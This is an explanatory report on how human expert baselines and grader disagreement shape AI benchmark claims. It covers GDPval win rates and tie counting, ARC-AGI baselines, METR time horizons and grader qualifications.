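# Human expert baselines in AI evaluation when expert graders disagree

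## What does it mean to measure an AI model against human experts?

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the tasks in an evaluation. Researchers compare an AI model's score with this baseline because the score alone is hard to interpret. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reports that the model, released in March 2026, succeeded at 75.0% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a desktop computer from screenshots. OpenAI puts human performance on the same test at 72.4%, so the model did slightly better than people.

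Much professional work has no such success rate. A legal memo or a sales presentation can be good in several ways at once, and there is no answer key for it. Evaluators therefore ask someone competent to judge the work, as firms and universities do. Usually they ask for a pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two answers to the same request, one from a model and one from a professional, and picks the better one. The share of comparisons that the model wins is its win rate. A model that does as well as the professionals has reached parity, which people usually infer from a win rate near 50%.

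GDPval, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) that OpenAI published in 2025, measures models against human experts. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) designed it to measure how well models do paid office work before the effects show up in slow statistics such as GDP growth or adoption rates.

### Performers and graders

A GDPval score depends on two groups of people. Performers do the task to provide the human baseline, and graders judge the deliverables, which are the finished work produced by the performers and the model. Experienced accountants may fill both roles. A different performer or grader can change the score even if the model stays the same.

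A model's market report might beat an analyst's rushed report but lose to the same analyst's best work. The verdict may also change with the grader, even if both reports stay the same, because one grader might first check whether the totals reconcile and another whether a client could follow the argument.

GDPval's own results show how much a comparison between models can depend on graders' tastes. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while OpenAI's GPT-5 did especially well at following instructions. Graders who cared more about layout would presumably have put Claude further ahead, and graders who were strict about instructions would have narrowed or closed the gap.

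### From a professional's task to a verdict

The GDPval team began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they selected the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. They counted an occupation as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were done digitally, with tasks weighted by factors such as importance and frequency. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, classified the tasks as digital or non-digital. That left 44 occupations with combined earnings of about $3 trillion a year. They include lawyers, software developers, registered nurses, film editors, order clerks and private detectives.

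Professionals from these occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable that the professional produced for it. An experienced professional needs about seven hours on average to complete a task. There are 1,320 tasks in all, at least 30 per occupation. The headline results come from a "gold subset" of 220 tasks, five per occupation, whose requests and reference files OpenAI has made public.

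*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026), a conference poster, includes a task for a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii, where incoming members can stay on the property while they buy or build a home. The concierge has to write a standard operating procedure for booking these stays, as a professionally branded, print-ready PDF with screenshots. The request comes with two files, one listing the steps and the other containing the screenshots. Two competent concierges would agree that a missing step is an error, but they could easily disagree about whether the document is "easy to follow" or "professionally branded".

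The model receives the same request and files. A grader from the same occupation then gets these along with the unlabelled deliverables, ranks the deliverables and writes a justification. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the outcome as a win, a tie or a loss for the model against the human baseline. Each comparison took the graders over an hour on average.

Removing labels is meant to keep graders from favouring people over machines, or one company's model over another's, but it worked only in part. Patwardhan and colleagues took model names out of the filenames but left style and content alone, and they acknowledge that some graders may have guessed the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

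Models also vary from one attempt to the next, so the team had each model do each task three times and gave every attempt to three different graders. That makes nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 over 220 tasks. At an hour or more per comparison, grading one model takes about 2,000 hours of professional time (own arithmetic, assuming graders completed every comparison).

Using three attempts evens out the model's luck, at least partly, and using three graders evens out differences of taste, but all nine comparisons set the model against the same human deliverable. If the performer did worse than usual on that deliverable, the model benefits in every comparison, and further grading would not reveal this.

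### The results, and who graded them

Patwardhan and colleagues tested seven models in the first round. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders rating 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than the professional's. At the launch, Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) described the leading models as "approaching parity with human professionals on many tasks". In the October 2025 version of their paper, Patwardhan and colleagues mistakenly wrote that models had matched or beaten the experts in "just over half the tasks". They corrected this to "just under half" in the version for ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

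Win rates varied widely around the average. The strongest models came near parity in government, retail trade and wholesale trade, while in some other sectors every model had a low win rate. Models did best on tasks that take a professional up to two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. Performance also depended on careful instructions. GPT-5 did worse in a side experiment where the team cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data. Graders had rated 89% of the original public tasks as well specified, so the 47.6% reflects performance on work with good instructions.

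Scores have risen considerably since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (December 2025) reported 70.9% wins or ties for GPT-5.2 Thinking, "according to expert human judges", and 74.1% for the larger GPT-5.2 Pro. The poster for *GDPval* also shows a top model at roughly 74%, with several others above 50%. OpenAI claimed 83.0% for GPT-5.4. The latest win rates against professionals found as of October 2026 come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (23 April 2026), which reported wins or ties of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

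OpenAI does not state in its announcements who graded GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. Human experts may well have done so, since they graded GPT-5.2 and since Patwardhan and colleagues recommend human comparison over their own automated grader, an AI model that judges in place of a person. Treating the rise from 47.6% to 84.9% as a trend assumes that the same kind of grader produced both figures.

The published scores for some newer models no longer involve a human baseline. The *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, adapts OpenAI's tasks but ranks models by Elo rating, the system used in chess, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side beats the other. The scale is anchored to another AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose rating is fixed at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866. On an earlier version of this benchmark, Artificial Analysis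 (2026) rated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the rating follows the usual chess formula, Sol would beat Astra about 56% of the time (own calculation). These ratings don't measure how either model would compare with a lawyer or a nurse. Patwardhan and colleagues had foreseen such a change and considered it an advantage of the method, since win rates won't reach a ceiling if evaluators keep replacing the baseline with something stronger.

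### What a tie is worth

All the win rates above count a tie as a success for the model, a choice that matters more than one might expect. OpenAI published scores for three models under different ways of counting, from which one can work out how often graders called a tie. In the table, the shares of ties and losses and the half-credit column are this report's own calculations, which assume that the first two published figures for each model come from the same comparisons.

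| Model | Clear wins | Ties | Losses | Wins or ties | Wins plus half the ties | OpenAI's "no ties" figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 3.3% | 61.2% | 38.8% | 37.2% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 49.8% | 21.1% | 29.1% | 70.9% | 60.4% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60.0% | 14.1% | 25.9% | 74.1% | 67.1% | 67.6% |

GPT-5.2 Thinking scores 49.8%, 61.0% or 70.9%, depending on how ties are counted. OpenAI does not define "no ties", but in all three rows the "no ties" score is within a percentage point of the result of counting each tie as half a win. One possible explanation is that graders had to choose a winner and split about evenly on comparisons they would otherwise have called ties.

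The growth in ties is more surprising. The share of wins or ties rose by 32.1 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking, and 17.8 of those points came from additional ties. This could be because the newer model's work is harder to distinguish from a professional's or because graders received different instructions about when to call a tie, and the published figures are consistent with either explanation.

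Ties also change the score that represents parity. A model is level with the professionals when it wins as often as it loses, so if ties count as successes, its score at parity is 50% plus half the share of ties. With 21.1% ties, that is 60.6%. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 70.9%, which supports OpenAI's statement that it outperforms the professionals on these tasks on this measure, but by a smaller margin than a comparison with 50% suggests. Claude Opus 4.1 was below parity however ties are counted, because graders preferred the professional's work in 52.4% of comparisons. There is little doubt that GPT-5.5 was above parity, because it lost 15.1% of comparisons and would be level only if about 70% were ties.

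The term "win rate" can mean wins alone or wins plus ties. Epoch AI notes that the public GDPval leaderboard carries a win rate and a separate figure for wins plus ties, and it charts the win rate by default. In a cost analysis, Patwardhan and colleagues define the win rate as how often graders rate the model's deliverable better than the human one, and they list GPT-5 at 39.0%. Despite that definition, the 39.0% seems to include ties, because OpenAI's later figures for GPT-5 are 35.5% for clear wins and 38.8% with ties included.

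### How often the graders agreed

Because three people graded each attempt, the GDPval team could check how often they reached the same verdict. They scored a verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader preferred the human one, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders with verdicts H1 and H2, the agreement is

1 − |H1 − H2|

If both graders in a pair prefer the model's work, their agreement is 1 − |1 − 1| = 1. If one prefers the model's work and the other calls a tie, their agreement is 1 − |1 − 0.5| = 0.5. If one prefers the model's work and the other prefers the professional's, their agreement is 1 − |1 − 0| = 0. The mean over three pairs, one of each kind, is 0.5, or 50%. The team averaged agreement over all pairs of graders who had judged the same attempt, then averaged the results over all attempts with at least two graders.

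The result for human graders was 70.8%. Between human graders and OpenAI's automated grader, which runs on GPT-5, it was 65.7%.

Graders can reach 50% agreement without examining the work, so an agreement of 70.8% should be compared with that figure rather than with zero. Two graders who toss coins to choose between "model" and "human" will agree half the time. A grader who calls every comparison a tie will have at least 50% agreement with any other grader. Measures such as Cohen's kappa correct for chance agreement, but Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa less directly applicable to verdicts on a three-point scale.

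If every attempt had exactly three graders and nobody called a tie, an attempt would score 1 when all three agreed and one third when they split two to one, because only one of the three possible pairs would agree. An average of 70.8% would then mean that the graders were unanimous on about 56% of attempts and split on about 44% (own calculation; ties would change the numbers somewhat).

The average also includes easy cases. Agreement was highest for the less capable models, because graders could more readily tell their work from a professional's and seldom preferred it. GPT-4o, the weakest OpenAI model tested, had a win rate of 12.5%. Some failures, such as a missing deliverable or a file that will not open, are easy to judge. Easy verdicts become rarer as models get closer to the professionals, so graders agree least about the models that might plausibly match them.

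### A second look at GPT-5's losses

The team also ran a follow-up that shows disagreement more directly. They took the tasks on which GPT-5's deliverable had lost to the professional's and asked other experts from the occupation how bad the failure was. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", for failures such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. Roughly 29% were either "catastrophic" or "bad", meaning unfit for use. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", meaning the model's work was usable but the professional's was stronger. A win rate omits these differences in severity because it counts a narrow defeat and a dangerous mistake as one loss each.

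In 23% of ratings, experts chose the remaining option, which was to disagree with the first grader and say that the model's work was better.

That is a high share, given the wording of the question. Three of the four options presupposed that the professional had won, and the fourth made clear that a colleague had already reached that verdict. People tend to go along with a verdict they know about. A fresh, blind comparison might well have produced more reversals, although it would also have allowed ties, which this question did not.

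These 23% of losses should not simply be counted as successes for GPT-5, because the team re-rated only the losses, which could only raise the score. Counting them would add about 14 points and lift the model from 38.8% to roughly 53%, past parity. Other experts would presumably have overturned some of GPT-5's successes too, and at the same 23% rate the score would fall back to about 44% (own calculation, which treats ties as wins and assumes that the ratings were spread evenly over the losses). The follow-up does show that many of the individual verdicts behind the 38.8% would have changed with a different grader.

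Two models can each win exactly half their comparisons, with no ties, for different reasons. The first beats the professional on half the tasks and loses on the other half, and the graders all agree on every task. The second produces work so close to the professional's that graders split evenly on every task. An employer would want to use these models quite differently, but the win rate doesn't distinguish them. Agreement between graders does, at 100% for the first and about 50% for the second. GDPval's human graders agreed 70.8% of the time, which is somewhat closer to the second case.

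## How is a human baseline set, and which humans does it represent?

In GDPval, the human baseline for each task is one deliverable by one professional. Evaluators can also set a baseline by giving people the same test as the model and scoring everyone by the same rule, by timing people at the task, or by asking experts to estimate how well or how quickly people would do it.

| Method | What it measures | Where differences between people enter |
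|---|---|---|
| One expert deliverable as the opponent | How often graders prefer the model's work to one professional's | Who supplied the deliverable, and how well they worked that day |
| People scored by the same rule as the model | The gap between the model's score and people's scores | Who took the test, and how the evaluator summarises their scores |
| The time people need | The length of task a model can complete | How fast the timed people work, and whether failed attempts count |
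| Experts' estimates | What experts expect of people | Which worker the experts have in mind |

Averaging over many tasks partly cancels out performers' good and bad days, but it does not remove the effect of choosing strong performers. If GDPval's highly experienced professionals are better than most people in their occupations, a model that matches them outperforms the typical worker. An evaluator could see how much performers differ by including a second professional's deliverable for each task as a control, but that would double the work of producing the baseline.

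### Twelve accountants, four tasks

Scoring several people separately on the same task shows how much their results vary, and the variation can be very large. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports a study by Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce data for training and testing AI models. Mercor hired 12 certified public accountants with an average of about five and a half years of experience. The tasks were four month-end closes, in which accountants check and finalise a company's books for the month. Each one required searching the company's files for the right numbers, doing the calculations and delivering a table of results.

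Working without AI, the accountants averaged about 37%, with scores ranging from 0% to about 90%. Most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% in all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes.

Claude scored 100%, above even the best accountant, so it leads however the accountants' scores are summarised. The choice of summary matters a great deal for earlier models. OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025. GPT-5 scored about 69%, nearly double the average but well below the top human score, so it could fairly have been described as better than the average accountant in the study or worse than the best.

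A sample of twelve people is also too small to estimate the average precisely. Suppose accountants' average scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a guess but plausible given the range. The 95% confidence interval around the 37% would run from about 21% to 53% (own calculation).

The task writers had expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level accountant 55%. The measured average was about 37%. Barton calls the participants junior, which would make the forecast seven points too low, but some firms might consider a licensed accountant with five years' experience mid-level, which would make it 18 points too high. The task writers therefore had a reasonable idea of the average, but a single expected score doesn't show that one attempt by a licensed accountant might earn 0% and another 90%.

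Mercor has a commercial interest in this kind of study, because it sells experts' work to AI developers. Fortune (2026) reported, citing a company spokesperson, that Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025. But Barton states the study's limits plainly and writes that Mercor considered withholding the results because people might misread them.

How the tasks were made matters more for interpreting the 37%. Their authors built them to defeat AI models, and Mercor then simplified them for the study. The authors made the tasks harder by adding realistic requirements that are easy to overlook. Current models seldom overlook such requirements, so designing the tasks around whatever models got wrong did not necessarily favour people. The requirements also built on one another, so one missed number could lead to a very low score. An accountant who handles each of ten such requirements correctly 90%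 of the time will get all ten right only about 35% of the time (own calculation, assuming that the slips are independent). In a real firm, a reviewer might catch the slip and the accountant would correct the table. One task author defended the requirements as realistic but told Mercor that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results".

### The average person, the best person or any two people

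ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions in AI reasoning. Each puzzle contains a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report testing candidate puzzles on 407 people from a wide range of occupations. None of the background factors they recorded, such as occupation or mathematical training, was clearly related to performance.

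These people solved 62% of the test grids they attempted, including grids from puzzles the team later discarded. For the final puzzles, Chollet and colleagues report success rates of 66% over all attempted test grids and 75% when they aggregate the results by task. They also report that each task was solved by at least two people, so a reader could take the human baseline to be anywhere from 62% to 100%.

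The 100% figure results from the team keeping only puzzles that at least two people had solved. This rule is easier to meet when more people try a puzzle, and between two and ten people tried each one. A puzzle that half of all people can solve has about a 99% chance of passing if ten people try it and a 25% chance if only two do (own calculation). At the screening stage, a puzzle also passed if two people had solved just one of its test grids, although about a third of the candidate puzzles had more than one grid.

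The 100% figure can be true even if no one solved every puzzle, because the two people who solved one puzzle may both have failed the next. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* says its author knows of no one who has solved all 120 tasks in the set used to score models. A model's score comes from one system attempting the whole set, so the natural comparison is with one person, such as the average test-taker.

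Other puzzle benchmarks have the same gap. In *ARCANA* (2026), a test of abstraction and analogy with 200 tasks, people averaged about 69%, but 96% of the tasks were solved by at least two people. One of the tasks depends on Kepler's second law of planetary motion, which only one of six participants knew. This task is too hard for people under the two-person rule, but it would have passed if the group had included a physics student or two. *H-ARC* (2024) used an even easier criterion for the original ARC puzzles and found that 98.8% of them were solved by at least one of about ten online participants. *H-ARC* notes that the share would probably rise if 1,000 people tried each puzzle. A baseline of this kind rises with the number of people tested, even if their ability stays the same.

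For ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, ARC Prize has already changed its choice of summary once. Players have to discover the rules and the goal of each game, and the score depends on how many actions they need. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model needs *a* actions, the model's score for the level is

(h / a)²

with an upper limit slightly above 100%. According to The Decoder, *h* originally came from the second-best of ten first-time players. In April 2026 ARC Prize switched to the median player, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that an unusually efficient run, which might owe something to luck, had been able to set the standard for a level.

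Suppose the second-best player needs 20 actions, the median player 30 and a model 60 (own example). If the score is the squared ratio of human to model actions, the model scores 11% against the second-best player and 25% against the median player for the same play. The median player took 1.5 times as many actions as the second-best, but squaring makes the model's score 2.25 times as high.

Even the median player is better than the name implies, because *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) takes the median only among people who finished the level. If four or five of the ten finish, the baseline is the third-best finisher, who is also the third-best of all ten. The other five or six people have no effect on it. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize again compares the model with the median among players who completed each level.

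The right summary of human scores depends on the claim being made. Two solvers are enough to show that a puzzle is solvable. Showing that a model does better than people usually do requires the mean or median score of everyone who tried, including those who failed. An employer who already has an excellent accountant would want to compare the model with the top human scores.

### The time people need

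METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, uses people to measure the difficulty of tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, then recorded how often each model succeeded at the same tasks. They fitted a curve to the results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

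Here *p* is the model's probability of success, *t* is the time people need for the task, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. σ converts any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The two logarithms cancel when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR calls this the model's 50% time horizon.

The horizon is therefore measured in human time. If the people METR timed had all taken twice as long, every *t* and every model's horizon would double, even though the models were the same.

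Most of the people timed for the baseline were outside contractors, skilled but new to the tasks, with an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Kwa and colleagues compared such contractors with METR's own staff on a handful of real issues from an internal software project, and the staff who maintained the project were 5 to 18 times faster. On one issue, a maintainer took 5 minutes and a contractor took 81, and both fixes could be merged unchanged. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times and lower than the maintainers' times would predict. A two-hour horizon therefore means work that would take a capable newcomer two hours, and someone who knows the project well might finish it in a small fraction of that time.

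On short tasks, some of the measured time has little to do with difficulty. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

METR combines different people's times using the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than the ordinary average. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicts models' performance better.

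They also left out every failed attempt, which is harder to justify. On the longer tasks, people succeeded 286 times, out of 558 attempts by one count in the paper and about 460 by another, so a large share of the attempts don't count toward the times. Many of the failures seemed irrelevant to a comparison with models, for example when someone lacked the expertise or got bored and gave up. But Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that counting only successes makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially the longest ones, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. This would understate the models' horizons.

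As a check, Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the human contractors in the same way as for the models. It was about one and a half hours, well below the eight hours per task for which METR was willing to pay them. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged contractors to abandon difficult tasks for ones where they could earn more. Still, by this measure, o3's horizon of about 110 minutes was already longer than that of the professionals who provided its baseline.

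### When nobody has done the task

The longest tasks are the most expensive to give to people, and evaluators often estimate the human times instead of measuring them. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only 5 of the 31 have measured human times, compared with 6 of the earlier 14, so the measured share fell from 43% to 16% (own calculation). METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval extending to 729 minutes, or just over 12 hours. The upper part of that interval is above eight hours, where most of the human times are estimates.

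In making these estimates for the original set of tasks, METR considered informal trial runs and the measured times of similar tasks. Later papers can reuse such estimates. *Think Fast* (2026) uses published human times for a public subset of METR's tasks, and the published time is the task creator's forecast where nobody had succeeded at the task. METR tries to distinguish measured times from estimates. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) labels each benchmark by whether people attempted every task, there are only approximate annotations or a sample, or all the times are estimates.

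SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs and feature requests from open-source software, gives some indication of how much wrong time estimates could distort a result. Its time ratings are annotators' estimates of how long an engineer would need after a few hours with the code. Kwa and colleagues found that the annotators had underestimated how long METR's contractors take, particularly on the easiest tasks. With those ratings, models' time horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. The underestimates may be one reason for the difference, because they shorten weaker models' horizons more than stronger models', which makes progress look faster.

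Other benchmarks use experts' estimates only to describe how big their tasks are. *APEX-Agents* (2026) contains 480 tasks modelled on professional work, and experienced professionals estimated that they take one to two hours on average. Readers can't tell from this estimate how many professionals would have completed the tasks correctly. Many might not have, given that Mercor's accountants scored 37% on average, with most attempts taking no more than three hours.

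### Time limits, tools, pay and authorship

A human baseline also depends on the conditions under which people worked. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested people on ARC-AGI-3, it asked them to wrap up each game after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. The models had no time limit, but on each level they had to stop after five times the median number of human actions. A model can think for a long time before a move without lowering its score, whereas a person who did so would have had less time to play.

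Participants received a fixed fee of $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. Some rushed, dropping difficult games in the hope of finding easier ones. The Foundation excluded these sessions because it thought the participants had misunderstood the incentive. METR's contractors had a similar incentive to give up early, so METR ignored their failures. Both decisions are reasonable if the aim is to measure what people can do when they try, but they may also exclude some people who found the task too hard.

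Evaluators also differ on which tools people may use. On most of its tasks, METR discarded attempts in which the person had used forbidden AI tools. However, people could use AI on seven eight-hour research-engineering tasks, and Kwa and colleagues note that this may have raised the human scores. Banning AI gives a cleaner comparison between person and model, but it makes the baseline less like normal work in occupations where people already use AI.

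The accountants in Mercor's study worked without the colleagues and previous knowledge of the company that they would have had in an office, and Barton acknowledges that this made the tasks harder. The setup also left out skills such as talking to clients and knowing which questions to ask. A model given the same files also lacks colleagues and background knowledge, so the comparison is fair in that both sides get the same information, but the accountants were still working under unusual conditions.

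A performer who wrote the task has the opposite advantage. In an accounting task, for example, they already know which file matters and where the traps are. According to Mercor (2026), more than 40 accountants with a median of 11 years' experience wrote and solved the tasks in the benchmark from which Barton's study took its four. Their solutions show that the tasks have an answer, but not how well a colleague seeing the request for the first time would do. The 12 outsiders' results give some idea of that, but the outsiders had only about half as much experience, so one can't tell how much of their difficulty came from not having written the tasks.

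GDPval also has this problem, because the professional who wrote each task also produced the deliverable that the model's output is compared with. That person knew exactly what the request meant and had probably done similar work for a real client. Another professional reading the request for the first time might misunderstand part of it, as a model might. The published win rates may therefore understate how well models would do against an equally experienced person who had not written the task.

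### "Superhuman" scores and what has changed since

Around 2020, language models began to beat the human baselines on popular tests of reading comprehension and language understanding, and some people described the results as superhuman. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined where those baselines came from in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* One of their main examples was SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tasks. The best systems outscored people on six of them.

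The systems had to answer every test question, but on almost all of these tasks people answered only some of them, often a random sample of 100. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the sample was 3% of the test. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others, and for one task the rate was unknown. The papers often left out basic details about the annotators, such as their number or background.

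The researchers also calculated the human scores in different ways. For one task they averaged individual scores, which gave 80%. For most of the others they had several people answer each question and took the majority answer. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority answer will be right about 94% of the time (own calculation). A system that scored 90% would therefore outscore each person but not the group's majority answer.

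Some of the answer keys were wrong. One passage explained that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel was "true". A person who understood the passage would lose a point, while a system might gain one by learning a pattern in the training data unrelated to the meaning.

Much has improved since then, at least in the most prominent evaluations. GDPval and METR recruit experienced professionals instead of anonymous online workers. The ARC Prize Foundation tests people in person, and for ARC-AGI-2 it paid them the equivalent of $77 to $100 an hour before bonuses (own calculation). Chollet and colleagues made proper human testing an explicit goal of ARC-AGI-2 because they had only two people's scores on the original benchmark's hidden puzzles. The publications describe the participants and conditions in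 enough detail for readers to find the weaknesses discussed above.

Experts are expensive, though, so samples are small. SuperGLUE's researchers could afford five people per question, whereas GDPval has one per task. METR's data also has another form of the mismatch between what people did and what models did. METR tests models on all 31 of its longest tasks but has measured human times for only five.

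Many benchmarks have no human baseline. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers, published between 2018 and 2024, that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 32.4% of the papers compared models with a human baseline, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages also depend on expert judgement. When two reviewers independently assessed a sample of 46 papers, their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. The exact percentages may be somewhat off, but reviewers would have to have misclassified many papers for the true share with a human baseline to be a majority.

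McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies to draw up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Under the standard, a developer that uses a human baseline should describe who the people were and how it recruited them, report statistics on their performance, explain how their test differed from the model's, and describe how it elicited their performance. A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another point of comparison. If people graded the answers, the developer should also report how far the graders agreed.

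The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could comply fully with a weak baseline, such as three graduate students, as long as it described them accurately. That description would at least let readers judge the comparison for themselves. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' model reports from that spring with the standard and found noticeable gaps in the detail they provided.

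## Who counts as a qualified grader?

A score depends on the graders as well as the performers, so evaluators also have to decide who is qualified to grade. They can ask for credentials or years in the job, or select people by interview and quiz. A more direct test is to have candidates grade work whose quality the evaluator already knows.

Patwardhan and colleagues required the professionals who wrote GDPval's tasks to have at least four years' experience in their occupation, and the average was 14. They also wanted a résumé showing recognition, promotion and management responsibility. Applicants had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz, and the team chose fewer than 10% of them to contribute tasks.

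The rules for graders are much less clear. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the graders as additional experts from the relevant occupation, but give no minimum years of experience or acceptance rate. The graders may have gone through the same process as the task writers, but the published account documents it only for the writers.

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) leaves a similar gap. The benchmark, from the data company Scale AI, has 1,100 legal and financial questions. The 182 professionals who wrote the questions and scoring rubrics all passed a résumé check and an internal assessment. Those in law needed a JD, the standard American law degree, or a foreign equivalent. Those in finance needed a master's degree, a CFA (a qualification for investment professionals) or at least six years' experience. An AI model graded the answers, and two experts also graded a sample as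 a check, but the paper's account of this check gives no separate entry rule for them.

All of these rules can let in poor graders. A JD shows that someone finished law school, but not that they have practised law. A recent graduate with a master's degree could meet PRBench's written requirement for finance. People can also spend years in a job without reviewing anyone else's work, although GDPval's preference for managers probably makes this less common among its graders.

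The GDPval team read the early tasks, identified the experts who consistently wrote good ones and trained them to review tasks before they entered the benchmark. This selected reviewers for demonstrated skill at writing tasks, which is not the same as skill at telling a good deliverable from a bad one. To test for the second skill, an evaluator could plant errors in some deliverables, such as an outdated tax rate, and admit the candidates who find them. This wouldn't work for matters of taste, such as how professional a brochure looks, because they have no answer key.

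### Do experts agree more than other people?

Specialists usually agree with each other more than laypeople do, at least in fiction and translation. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers trained in creative writing master's programmes and 516 college-educated general readers. Both groups compared pairs of passages, up to 450 words long, that imitated the same well-known author. In each pair, one of the 28 writers had written one passage and an AI model had written the other. Without knowing who had written which, they chose the better-written passage and the one closer to the author's style.

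Some of the AI passages came from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models given only instructions and examples. The rest came from versions of ChatGPT that the researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, on one author's complete works.

In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Toral and colleagues compared professional translators with non-experts while re-examining a claim that machine translation had reached human parity. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) repeated the comparison for three translation directions. The table gives chance-corrected agreement.

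| Work judged | Agreement among specialists | Agreement among non-specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction, instructed models: quality | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Fiction, instructed models: style | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Fiction, fine-tuned models: quality | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Fiction, fine-tuned models: style | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Translation, 2018 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| English to German, 2020 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

The evidence on translation is weaker than the table suggests. For German to English, the 2020 comparison had two translators and one non-translator. The translators' agreement with each other was 0.32, and their agreement with the non-translator was 0.11 and 0.13. The lower agreement may only reflect that one person's unusual preferences.

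The two kinds of grader can also reach different verdicts, which matters more for a claim of parity. In the fiction study, the published odds ratios imply that specialists preferred the instructed models' writing in about 27% of quality comparisons, well below parity, while general readers preferred it in about 57%. These percentages are our own calculation, using a conversion that reproduces the probabilities published for the fine-tuned models. Toral and colleagues found a milder disagreement in translation, where non-experts were more lenient than experts and saw a smaller gap between human and machine.

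Experts and laypeople disagree partly because they look for different things. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found that one cluster of readers, mostly laypeople, cared about features such as readability and varied vocabulary. Another, mostly experts, gave more weight to how a text developed its themes and to its expressive style. An expert and a layperson may therefore disagree even when both judge carefully.

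### Why agreement does not prove competence

Graders can agree because they share a mistake. If three accountants learned the same outdated rule, they may all prefer a report that applies it. The 28 writers had similar training, so some of their agreement may reflect tastes picked up in writing programmes. Graders can also disagree without being incompetent. Chakrabarty and colleagues expected general readers to agree less because their tastes vary.

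Agreement can also be high because one verdict is much more common than the other. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed individual points from peer reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. Pairs of scientists agreed on whether the point was correct in 85.8% of 908 cases, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.28. They would have agreed about 80% of the time if they had guessed at random, giving each verdict as often as they actually did (own calculation).

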